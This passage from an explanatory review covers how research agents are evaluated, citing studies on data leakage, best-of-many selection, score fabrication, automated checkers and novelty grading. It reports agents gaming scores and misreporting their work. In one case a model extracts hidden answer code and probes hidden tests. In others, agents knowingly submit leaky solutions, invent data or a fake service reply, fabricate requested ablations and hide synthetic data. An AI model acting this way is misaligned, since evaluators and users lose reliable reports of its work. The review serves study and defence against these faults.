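Outside such planted tests, leakage can be hard to notice because it looks like good performance. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarises an October study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, even with stronger models or more complex agent software, and solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. A developer who keeps the solutions with the highest reported accuracy will therefore tend to keep those with leakage. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with leakage creating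 the gap between the measure and the goal.

*LeakBench* (2026) found the same problem in medicine, where agents built models to predict patients' risks from hospital records. Such a model can look nearly perfect if it uses information that doctors would not yet have when the prediction is made. The LeakBench audit therefore traces where each piece of data came from, and a model fails if the origin of any piece is missing.

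An agent can also create a leak in data it generates itself. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that simulated electrical signals from a formula, with different settings for each class, and trained a classifier to tell the classes apart. To improve the classifier's input, it then fitted the same formula to the noisy signals, which recovered the settings that defined the classes. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, exactly the gain reported in the original paper. The agent treated the match as confirmation, and a scorer that compared only the numbers would have done the same.

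### Do explicit rules help?

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to take shortcuts. In half of the BaitBench runs, the prompt included a warning against leakage, duplicates, overlapping sources and other shortcuts. The hacking rate was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

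The agents often recognised the shortcut, so ignorance doesn't explain this well. In 34.7% of the runs where it hacked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its solution was valid but submitted it anyway. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but the hacking rate barely changed. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents hacked in 56.3% with this instruction and 55.6% without it.

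Rules against specific acts may work better. PostTrainBench forbids agents to train on test questions, change the scoring file or start from a different model. When Prasad and colleagues removed these rules in a small side experiment, agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of the four runs that kept the rules. The runs differed in length and in the model the agent was training, so this is weak evidence.

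An instruction can also describe the right procedure instead of forbidding the wrong one. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built forecasting models and reported the scores they expected those models to get. Consecutive periods in the data were nearly identical, so agents that held out random periods for validation tested their models on data very similar to the training data. In 26 of 28 such runs, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the real one. When the prompt included an instruction to leave a gap between the training and validation periods, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

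The two results are consistent if many of the financial agents made an honest mistake, which a clear instruction can correct. The BaitBench agents often already knew about the problem, so they learned little from a warning. A rule still makes it clear afterwards what counts as a violation, even though evaluators can't rely on it to prevent hacking.

### The best of many noisy runs

An agent can get a false gain by repeating noisy training runs and reporting the best result, as in InnovationEval. It doesn't need to tamper with the scorer or find a leak to do this.

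The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a useless method has normally distributed scores, and measure each score in standard deviations from the mean. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one run scores below x. The best of n independent runs is below x only if all of them are:

P(best < x) = Φ(x)ⁿ

The expected value of the best run is then

E(best) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

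where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The formula has a simple reading. Any of the n runs could be the best, and for a run with score x to be the best, the other n − 1 must all fall below x.

For ten runs, the integral gives about 1.54. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points above the mean, so the method appears to beat a baseline at the mean by that much. The false gain is about 0.28 points with two runs and about 1.25 with a hundred.

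The same calculation applies to ten different changes that all do nothing, so a search that keeps any edit with a better score will collect some lucky ones, such as the changes of random seed in Karpathy's autoresearch. Real improvements are inflated by the same amount. A method that is 0.3 points better will appear to gain 1.07 points if the agent reports the best of ten runs.

Averaging reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an agent runs each of ten useless methods four times and compares the averages, the standard deviation of those averages falls to 0.25, and the false gain of the top-scoring method falls to about 0.38. The simplest remedy is to run the top-scoring method again and report only the new results. If the method is useless, its expected gain in the new runs is zero, no matter how many attempts came before.

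Fable selected in this way when it searched for fast machines in the CIFAR contest. It spent about 60 rounds on the search in one run, and in another it called near-identical copies of its program "risk-free lottery tickets".

An agent that controls the whole study can choose a favorable test as well as a favorable run. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, and found that they tended to pick easier benchmarks over representative ones and report results selectively. Rerunning the winner on the same easy benchmark would not reveal the biased choice of benchmark, so someone other than the agent has to choose the final test.

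*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues) suggests another check, which is to alter the data in reasonable ways and see whether the agent can still tell signal from noise. If it can't, its original conclusion deserves little trust, even if the score was high.

### How to count a run that cheated

Once evaluators find cheating, they must decide what to do with the affected runs. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

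| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluators leave those attempts out. None of these rates clearly measures its real ability, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have solved it honestly.

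The uncertainty grows with task length. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far beyond that range. After discarding runs, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring how often the model delivers acceptable work, but it can underestimate what the model can do. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

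The cheating rate is also specific to the test, and METR notes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in programming work, GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users ask for more often than GPT-5.5 does, but that the absolute rates are low.

Publishing all three estimates, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much the result depends on which one is used. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should similarly publish its leakage checks, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks if there is one. If the flaw can be repaired, evaluators can also fix the task and rerun the model to get the evidence that the spoiled run could not provide.

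### Is an unintended solution a hack or a finding?

Nobody told Fable to shrink the images in the CIFAR contest or to let the chip cool down. The evaluators accepted the first idea and rejected the second because only the first made training more efficient. An unintended solution is therefore not necessarily a hack, and a good test should allow legitimate ones.

Evaluators have used two main ways to decide whether an agent cheated. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. The BaitBench judges looked mainly at the solution and at whether its success carried over to the hidden test. The two approaches can give different verdicts, as they did when agents read forbidden labels but submitted a harmless solution.

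Some of the BaitBench solutions that the judges counted as hacks could have come from a competent statistician who expected the old sources to return. In half of the runs, the prompt called only for the best public score and did not mention that the hidden test would use new sources. A hospital that sees the same patients repeatedly would want a model that uses each patient's usual blood pressure, and statisticians routinely build such models. The runs with an explicit warning about new sources are better evidence, and the hack rate in those runs was still 54.0%.

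Whether such a solution is a finding depends on what the agent claims. An agent that used the remembered offsets can truthfully claim that its model predicts well for devices already measured, but not that it predicts well for any device. Evaluators can write down the claim that a high score should support, test the solution where that claim predicts success, such as on new devices or other machines, and give credit to any method that passes, even an unexpected one.

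Whether a technique counts as cheating is sometimes a matter of convention. Preparing the data before the clock starts saves measured time on any machine, so a rerun would not expose it. Fable openly listed this as one of its main techniques and seems to have treated it as fair. The evaluators objected that the record holder's time included the same work, so the comparison was unequal. That is a good reason, but a rule written before the contest would have been better. Evaluators who decide only after seeing a result may be tempted to call any surprising success a hack.

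Agents can rarely score well without doing the research when the check covers the whole goal. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication method, for example, is either correct or not. For most research tasks, the check covers only part of the goal, so evaluators need to know how the agent got its score. If the agent discloses a shortcut, they can try to repair the task. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked BaitBench runs and explicitly questioned it in only 1.1%.

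## When do agents invent or overstate results?

Agents sometimes report numbers that no experiment produced, whereas an agent that games a score usually has a real number to report, even if it means little. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a sensor data file that contained nine column headings and no readings. The model reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature statistics for machines that weren't in the file, and recommended a maintenance schedule.

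### Fabrication, selective reporting and honest error

Fabrication means reporting data, experiments or references that do not exist. In selective reporting, the agent reports real results but leaves out others that would change the reader's conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in InnovationEval by not mentioning its repeated training runs.

Agents can also make honest errors, where they do the work and report what they found, but a mistake makes the result wrong. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a method for spotting images that belong to none of the known categories. The agent adjusted each batch of images using statistics from that batch. But the evaluation code put familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches, so the statistics revealed which kind each batch contained, and the method appeared to improve when it had not.

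Evaluators can rarely tell what an agent intended, so it is more practical to use the records to check whether the experiment ran, whether the report covers all the relevant runs, and whether the code does what the text describes.

Inventing or overstating results is a different problem from reward hacking, which concerns how an agent got its score rather than whether its report is true. An agent can hack a score and describe the trick accurately, as Fable 5 did when it listed untimed data preparation among its main techniques. An agent can also invent results when there is no score to raise. The two problems overlap when a grader reads only the finished paper, because an invented result can then earn a higher grade.

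### Tasks that cannot be completed honestly

Agents may fabricate results because the task specification gives them no acceptable way to report a failure. If it demands a finished paper with a table of results, and an experiment fails or the data are missing, the agent must either fail the task or fill the table with something other than real results. Language models can easily produce plausible substitutes. Training may strengthen the habit, since a grader that accepts only finished papers gives an honest explanation the same score as no work at all.

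SciIntegrity-Bench tests whether agents invent or overstate results, using 33 scenarios built around 11 traps, such as missing data, an unavailable tool or a laboratory notebook with gaps. The agent can end a run by declaring the task done or by quitting and explaining why. Yang and colleagues ran seven models on every scenario and compared the reports and logs with checklists prepared in advance. They found misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or unsound methods in 34.2%.

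Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one scenario, GPT-5.2 failed two and Kimi 2.5 Pro failed twelve. Developers have since released newer models. The type of trap also mattered. No model peeked at test data or reported only the favourable metrics, but the models had problems in 17 of 21 runs with missing data and in 20 of 21 runs with a tool they could not use or a protocol they could not follow. In one of these runs, Qwen had no key for the AI service it was supposed to use, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message ID and usage statistics, and analysed that.

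Some agents overstated what real data showed. Kimi found a sudden jump in a series of flame-speed measurements, which should have fallen steadily as pressure rose. It presented the jump as evidence of two combustion regimes and offered four physical explanations, but never considered measurement error.

To test the effect of pressure, Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data scenarios with two versions of the prompt. One version included an instruction never to ask for help and listed "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty" among the forbidden actions. The other left out such instructions.

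| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent used synthetic data | 36 of 63 runs (57.1%) | 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) |
| Agent did not disclose it | 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) | 2 of 63 runs (3.2%) |

Without the pressure, agents were much more open about making up data, but they made it up just as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have a built-in preference for completing tasks. That is plausible, but even without the pressure, the prompt did not list an explanation of the missing data as an accepted deliverable. Testing a third prompt that listed one would help distinguish the effect of a preference in the model from that of a gap in the specification.

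Disclosure also fixes only part of the problem. Agents often mentioned a limitation in one section and left the findings, tables and recommendations unchanged.

The abstract suggests that all seven models generate synthetic data when the real data are missing, but GPT-5.2 never did so in its 18 repeat runs. One of the three scenarios included a week of real measurements, and the models almost always worked with those. Each trap has only three scenarios, and the researchers labelled the runs themselves without measuring how well they agreed. The experiment is good evidence that pressure makes agents hide what they did, but weak evidence about how often fabrication happens in ordinary research.

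### A reviewer's request for more experiments

Requests for revisions can also lead an agent to invent results. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper. The AI reviewers of its drafts sometimes asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to measure how much that part contributes. The writing agent often invented these studies, and the review score went up. The reviewers saw only the paper, so they couldn't tell that the studies had never been run.

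Miyai and colleagues told the writing agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for an experiment it didn't have. They also gave it fuller summaries of the real experiments, with each one's settings and outcome in an easy-to-read format. The summaries were particularly important, because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little information.

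Even with both remedies, some of the final papers described experiments that never took place. These were usually in the ablations or further analysis, which readers are less likely to check than the main results.

The review score was a poor guide to which drafts were reliable. For one of the baseline papers, the researchers chose a draft that scored 6 over drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring drafts contained more invented numbers and claims. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Miyai and colleagues show how feedback can lead to fabrication, but they do not count how often it happened.

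### Four controlled tests

It is hard to tell from a finished paper whether an agent chose its data and metrics fairly. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, therefore built a task they fully controlled, in which an AI system has to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They invented the task, so no model could have seen it in training. They used it to test two systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four faults.

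| Fault | Test | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | Choose 4 of 20 datasets without knowing their difficulty | Chose the first four listed in 82.4% of selections | Chose from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it saw the best existing scores, and 18.0% when it did not |
| Data leakage | Work with labels that limit honest accuracy to about 70% or 80% | No peeking, but 2 of 20 runs used part of the data or synthetic data | No peeking, but 5 of 20 runs used part of the data or synthetic data |
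| Metric misuse | Report on two equally valid metrics, one of which noise has made worse | Choice depended on the order of the metrics in the prompt | Reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs |
| Selection after the fact | Pick the best of five experiments after the researchers reversed the test scores | Picked the experiment with the worst training results 10.0% of the time, up from 1.0% | Picked it 49.0% of the time, up from 0% |

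Of the two systems, only AI Scientist-v2 preferred easy benchmarks. Agent Laboratory mostly used whichever benchmarks came first, which is careless but not biased towards a good result. Neither system chose metrics because they made its results look better.

The leakage test randomly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the samples. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would still get those samples wrong, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three runs, but this was because it had replaced or cut down the data. The papers from both systems sometimes omitted such changes, so readers would have believed that the scores came from the original test.

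The clearest fault appeared in the last test, where both systems used test-set scores to select experiments without being told to. Both use a language model to decide which experiment to pursue or report, and this model can see the test scores. When Luo and colleagues reversed those scores and left the training and validation results unchanged, the choices shifted towards experiments that looked good only on the test set. Developers can prevent this by hiding the test scores until the selection is final.

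The models behind these systems are now old, and newer ones seem to avoid some of the faults. SciIntegrity-Bench includes close variants of the benchmark-choice and leakage tests, and the seven models it tested failed only one of 42 runs on them. But a better model does not remove the selection fault if the software still shows the model the test scores.

### How common is it?

Estimates of how often agents fabricate results vary widely. Yang and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of open-ended machine-learning research, found that 80% of agents' results were fabricated or invalid. This is an early figure, and "invalid" can include honest failures.

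Chen, Zhao and colleagues give a more detailed count in *FABSCORE*. Their system, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract each reported number or figure label from a paper, compare it with the code and logs, and rerun experiments where necessary. It checked 6,978 claims in 144 papers by AI systems or with an AI as the main author. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The share classed as fabricated was about half for MLR-Agent, the research agent from MLR-Bench, and 0.4% for FARS, from 2026.

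FabScore defines fabrication very broadly, as any mismatch between the paper and the code or results, so it includes wrong formulas and ordinary bugs. Counting only mock data and hard-coded or simulated values that replaced part of an experiment leaves about 590 claims, or 8% of the total. This narrower count is closer to what most people mean by fabrication, although some of the other mismatches may also be invented results.

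The choice of agent makes a large difference even when the task is the same. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, three coding agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, and the researchers compared every paper with the code, logs and output files behind it.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that contradict their code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
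| Papers with false references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours of work per paper | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on the work. In one of its papers, the code contained prewritten benchmark results and generated the "measurements" by varying them randomly. A Claude Code paper reported testing 87 programs, but the files supported only 20. Codex was much more reliable, partly because it attempted less. Many of its papers were small pilot studies, so a low fabrication rate does not mean the research was good. "False references" also includes real papers cited with incorrect details, some of which may be honest errors.

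### Papers with and without their artifacts

Most of these faults are invisible in the finished paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave the Claude Code papers an average of 5.45, between the averages for rejected and accepted human papers at a leading conference (5.34 and 5.59). Three AI reviewers that could also open the files, and were told to compare every number in the tables with the results file, then scored the same papers. The average fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex.

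Access to the files may not explain the whole drop, because the second group of reviewers also used different models and instructions. Scores also varied a lot between individual reviewers, with Codex giving an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7 to the same 117 papers.

In a cleaner comparison, Luo and colleagues had one language model look for the four faults in 800 cases, half of which contained the fault in question. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. The researchers planted some of the faults, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The result still supports their recommendation that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

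### Linking numbers to their sources

If the files are available, searching them for each number in the paper catches numbers that appear nowhere in them, but misses most other problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that in papers by nine research agents, the unsupported numbers were mostly real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

Suppose a results file lists a validation accuracy of 0.81 and a test accuracy of 0.77 for the same run. If the paper reports a test accuracy of 0.81, a search of the file for "0.81" will succeed even though the claim is false. A useful link between a claim and its evidence therefore has to identify the experiment, metric and run as well as the file. A checker that requires all of this can confirm claims very reliably, but it fails to confirm many true ones, for instance when one sentence reports several numbers. An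 unconfirmed claim may still be true, so it needs a closer look.

Creating these links while the agent works is easier than reconstructing them later. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a format in which each claim has an entry that states the conditions under which it holds and what would disprove it. The entry links to the supporting experiments, which link to code, settings and logs. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds a program for each claim that tests whether the evidence supports it. A simpler measure is to fill in the tables automatically, which greatly reduced copying errors in Jr. AI Scientist's ablation results. BixBench3 avoids the problem by scoring the output files directly.

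A link shows where a number came from, but not whether an experiment produced it. One conference paper in the FabScore study reported a success rate of 85.5%, which could be traced to a script that added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. An auditor therefore has to read the code too, and preferably run it. The audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) reruns the submitted solution, compares the score with the one in the paper, and checks whether the description of the method matches the code. For papers whose authors recorded sources as they wrote, it also measures the share of numerical claims that match an entry in the experiment log.

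### How good are automated checkers?

A checker, like an LLM judge, can be described by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are real errors. Given logs and code, the checker used by Luo and colleagues found 78.3% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30.0% of the sound cases. Its precision depends on how common errors are. If 100 of 1,000 papers were faulty, a checker with these rates would flag about 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones, so its precision would be 78 / 348, or 22%.

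FabScore has very high precision when it uses Claude Code. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications (98.6%) it reported in 30 papers. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall because finding every fabrication by hand would take too much work. But when FabScore used Codex on the same papers, the experts confirmed 270 of the 337 fabrications it reported. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code missed at least 47% of the fabrications.

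Recall has improved rapidly on at least one kind of research, economics papers on the effects of government policies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes CRED, a benchmark for finding errors in these papers. It consists of a codebook of error types and a test of how many known errors a checker finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed checkers because their project had generated 1,000 of these papers between January and April 2026, far too many to review by hand.

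Around March 2025, the best automated checkers caught about 30% of errors. By February 2026, they caught five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, caught 99%. The price of a checker that catches half of errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. These results suggest that Luo and colleagues' 2025 figures now greatly understate what automated checkers can do.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single known error. Recall is lower when a paper contains several, and the checkers' confidence ratings are not yet reliable enough to use in deciding which papers a person should review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, so it's not clear how many false alarms come with the 99% recall.

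A benchmark of known error types also can't show how many errors of other types a checker misses. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors in a collection of papers belong to types in the codebook. A checker that finds 99% of those and none of the others would find only about 59% of all the errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that their codebook is complete, and they expect to extend it.

Recall can vary a great deal even among known types of fault. The auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* found all 23 planted claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 5 of 23 planted "orphan" experiments, which were not connected to any claim. An experiment that a paper never mentions can be a sign of selective reporting, though it seems less serious than a claim that cites a non-existent experiment.

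### Accepting "not feasible" as a result

Better detection helps only after an agent has invented a result. Developers can also reduce the incentive to invent one by letting the agent report that the task was not feasible, and by scoring that report.

A simple calculation shows how the two approaches work together. Suppose that a finished result earns 1 point, a justified report of infeasibility earns r points, and an invented result costs c points if the checker detects it, which happens with probability d. Inventing a result then earns an average of (1 − d) − dc points, so honesty pays better when:

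r > 1 − d(1 + c)

Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore detected, so d is at most about 0.15 for a reviewer of this kind. If the specification gives no credit for an honest report (r = 0), the penalty c has to exceed 5.7 points for fabrication to score worse than honesty on average. If an honest report earns half a point, a penalty of 2.4 is enough. If the checker also opens the files and catches 60% of fabrications, the same half point makes honesty score higher without any penalty. Reinforcement learning favours whichever behaviour scores higher on average, even if the model never does this calculation.

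Agents that can report a task as infeasible may give up too easily, a risk that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The agents in the shadow evaluations already tended to stop early. A report of infeasibility therefore needs its own check. The agent should state what is missing, what it tried, and which evidence shows that the task can't be done, so that an evaluator can confirm, for example, that the sensor file has no rows. If a benchmark also mixes possible and impossible tasks, an agent that always quits will score badly.

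This works best when the evaluator knows which tasks are impossible. On an open research question, often nobody knows whether a better method exists, and six failed attempts do not prove that a seventh would fail. Evaluators can still give credit for an accurate account of the six attempts, as long as the agent does not claim that no solution exists.

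## Can novelty be graded?

Logs and code can show that an experiment took place, but not that its result is new. Many research agents therefore use a novelty check to choose which ideas get computing time, and developers often cite novelty scores as evidence that their systems do original research. But people use "novel" to mean several things.

### Four meanings of "novel"

Suppose an agent proposes a mixture for a battery electrolyte. The idea may be new to the agent, not found in its training data or in anything it read during the task. It may be absent from the published literature. It may surprise experts, who would not have thought of it themselves. Or it may later turn out to matter, because other chemists use it or build on it.

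An idea can be novel in one sense and not in another. A mixture from a forgotten paper could be new to the agent and surprise most chemists, even though it is in the literature. A random blend of twelve salts is probably not in the literature, but it is unlikely to matter.

| Grading method | What the grader compares | Meaning it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a known result | The agent's answer with a result it has not seen | New to the agent |
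| Expert ratings | The idea with what the expert knows and expects | Surprising to experts |
| Novelty remarks in peer reviews | A whole paper with what the reviewers know | Surprising to experts |
| Asking a language model | The idea with a scale and the model's training | None directly; it estimates what experts would say |
| Searching for related papers | The idea with the most similar papers found | Absent from the literature |
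| Papers dated after a cutoff | The idea with what researchers published later | Absent from earlier literature and later taken up |
| Predicted citations | The idea with papers that attracted citations | Later shown to matter |

Even "absent from the literature" needs a definition, because most new work reuses old parts. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, count both new combinations of known elements and known elements in new contexts as novel. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, call an idea novel if it differs from every paper they compare it with in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. This definition is generous, because a known solution to a known problem passes if someone proposes to test it in a new way.

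### What experts notice

The best-known result about AI and novelty comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), in which 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote one idea about better ways to prompt language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing their origin. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

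The comparison favoured the agent in one respect, because it submitted its best ideas and the researchers did not. It had 4,000 rough ideas per topic to choose from, though only about 200 were distinct. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and tested whether the halves agreed about which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference reviewers could see the results of the research, which probably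 made agreement easier.

A few months later, in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume that each one copied earlier work and to look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals generated with the 2024 agent's code, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist. When an expert found substantial borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors to confirm it. They confirmed 12 cases (24%). Including the claims that nobody could confirm, the total was 18 (36%).

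One of the four published examples matched, step by step, an existing method for measuring a model's uncertainty. Its "resonance graph" was the original paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the match, probably because they were judging how new the idea seemed rather than searching for a source.

The experts were told to assume copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by two or more points on the five-point scale. AI systems wrote all 50 documents, so the study doesn't show whether people borrow less. But it does show that an idea already in the literature can surprise a competent reviewer.

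### Asking a language model

The simplest method is to ask a language model to score the idea on a scale. *MLR-Bench* (2025) reserves scores of 9 and 10 for "groundbreaking" work that is likely to have a lasting impact on its field. This combines originality and future importance in a single number, so readers can't tell from a low score which was missing.

Language models did poorly at this in 2024. The best one that Si and colleagues tested agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later evidence that language models concentrate on technical validity when they write reviews, and focus less on novelty than expert reviewers do.

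Schopf and Färber published RINoBench in March 2026 to test models on a larger scale. It contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. They averaged these scores and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A model receives a summary of the idea and the abstracts of about 25 related papers on average, and must give a score and a justification.

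GPT-5, the best of seven models, achieved a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for each of the five scores, so rare scores count as much as common ones. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s, and none gave a 1 to any of the 15 test ideas that deserved it.

Schopf and Färber point out that the models were rarely far off. GPT-5's average error was 0.93 points. But a program that gave every idea a 3 would do better on this measure. The test set contains 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas with scores from 1 to 5, so the program's average error would be:

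(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 = 0.86

Its macro-F1 would be only 9.6, so GPT-5 did learn something from the ideas, but not much.

The justifications were much better than the scores. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the human arguments about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new, and almost none of its arguments lacked support. A model that can list similarities and differences may still be unable to assess how much they matter. These figures may somewhat overstate the quality of the justifications, because one language model condensed the reviewers' comments into the reference justifications and another did the comparison.

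Newer models have not made the method reliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) tested six more recent judges. ICLR no longer publishes novelty scores, so the team used a language model to extract every passage in the 2026 conference's written reviews that praised or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers had to meet the opposite conditions. The team also paired the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in one attempt, without access to the literature.

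The judges had to pick the more novel idea in each pair, and small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy on the pairs with generated ideas by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs.

Some judges did well under some conditions. With one prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 92.5 at separating novel papers from generated ideas when it judged ideas one at a time. But these were extreme cases, the best papers at a leading conference and quick ideas from an older model. A developer comparing two good research agents needs finer distinctions. When Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on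 average.

The labels also have a weakness, because nobody rated most of the generated ideas and the team assumed they were less novel than the best papers. A professor checked 30 of the pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and agreed with the assumption every time. The finding that judges contradict themselves holds even if some labels are wrong, because it depends only on comparing each judge's verdicts with one another.

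### Looking for the nearest paper

Another approach is to search for earlier work before judging. The checker by Shahid and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. It collects candidate papers, using keywords from the idea and a search for similar passages.
2. It converts the idea and the papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the 100 closest papers.
3. A language model ranks these by whether they share the idea's field of application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation, and keeps the top ten.
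4. A language model compares the idea with the ten papers, using examples labelled by experts, and answers "novel" or "not novel" with reasons.

The third step has a large effect on the results. In a test on 58 ideas known not to be novel, the full system recognised about 90% of them. When it ranked papers by general relevance instead of by the specific parts of the idea, it recognised only 14%, although on average eight of the ten papers were the same. The paper that shows an idea isn't novel can easily be one of the two that differ.

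Another test used 32 ideas, 13 of which were also among the 58, with the ten papers already chosen. The checker agreed with the experts' label 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.59. Rearranging its formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.81 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.54

The experts labelled 19 of the ideas novel and 13 not novel. These counts and the published recall imply that the checker was right about 18 of the 19 novel ideas but only 8 of the 13 others, so five of its six mistakes were calling an old idea new. A checker that assigned the same number of "novel" verdicts at random would therefore have agreed with the experts about 54% of the time.

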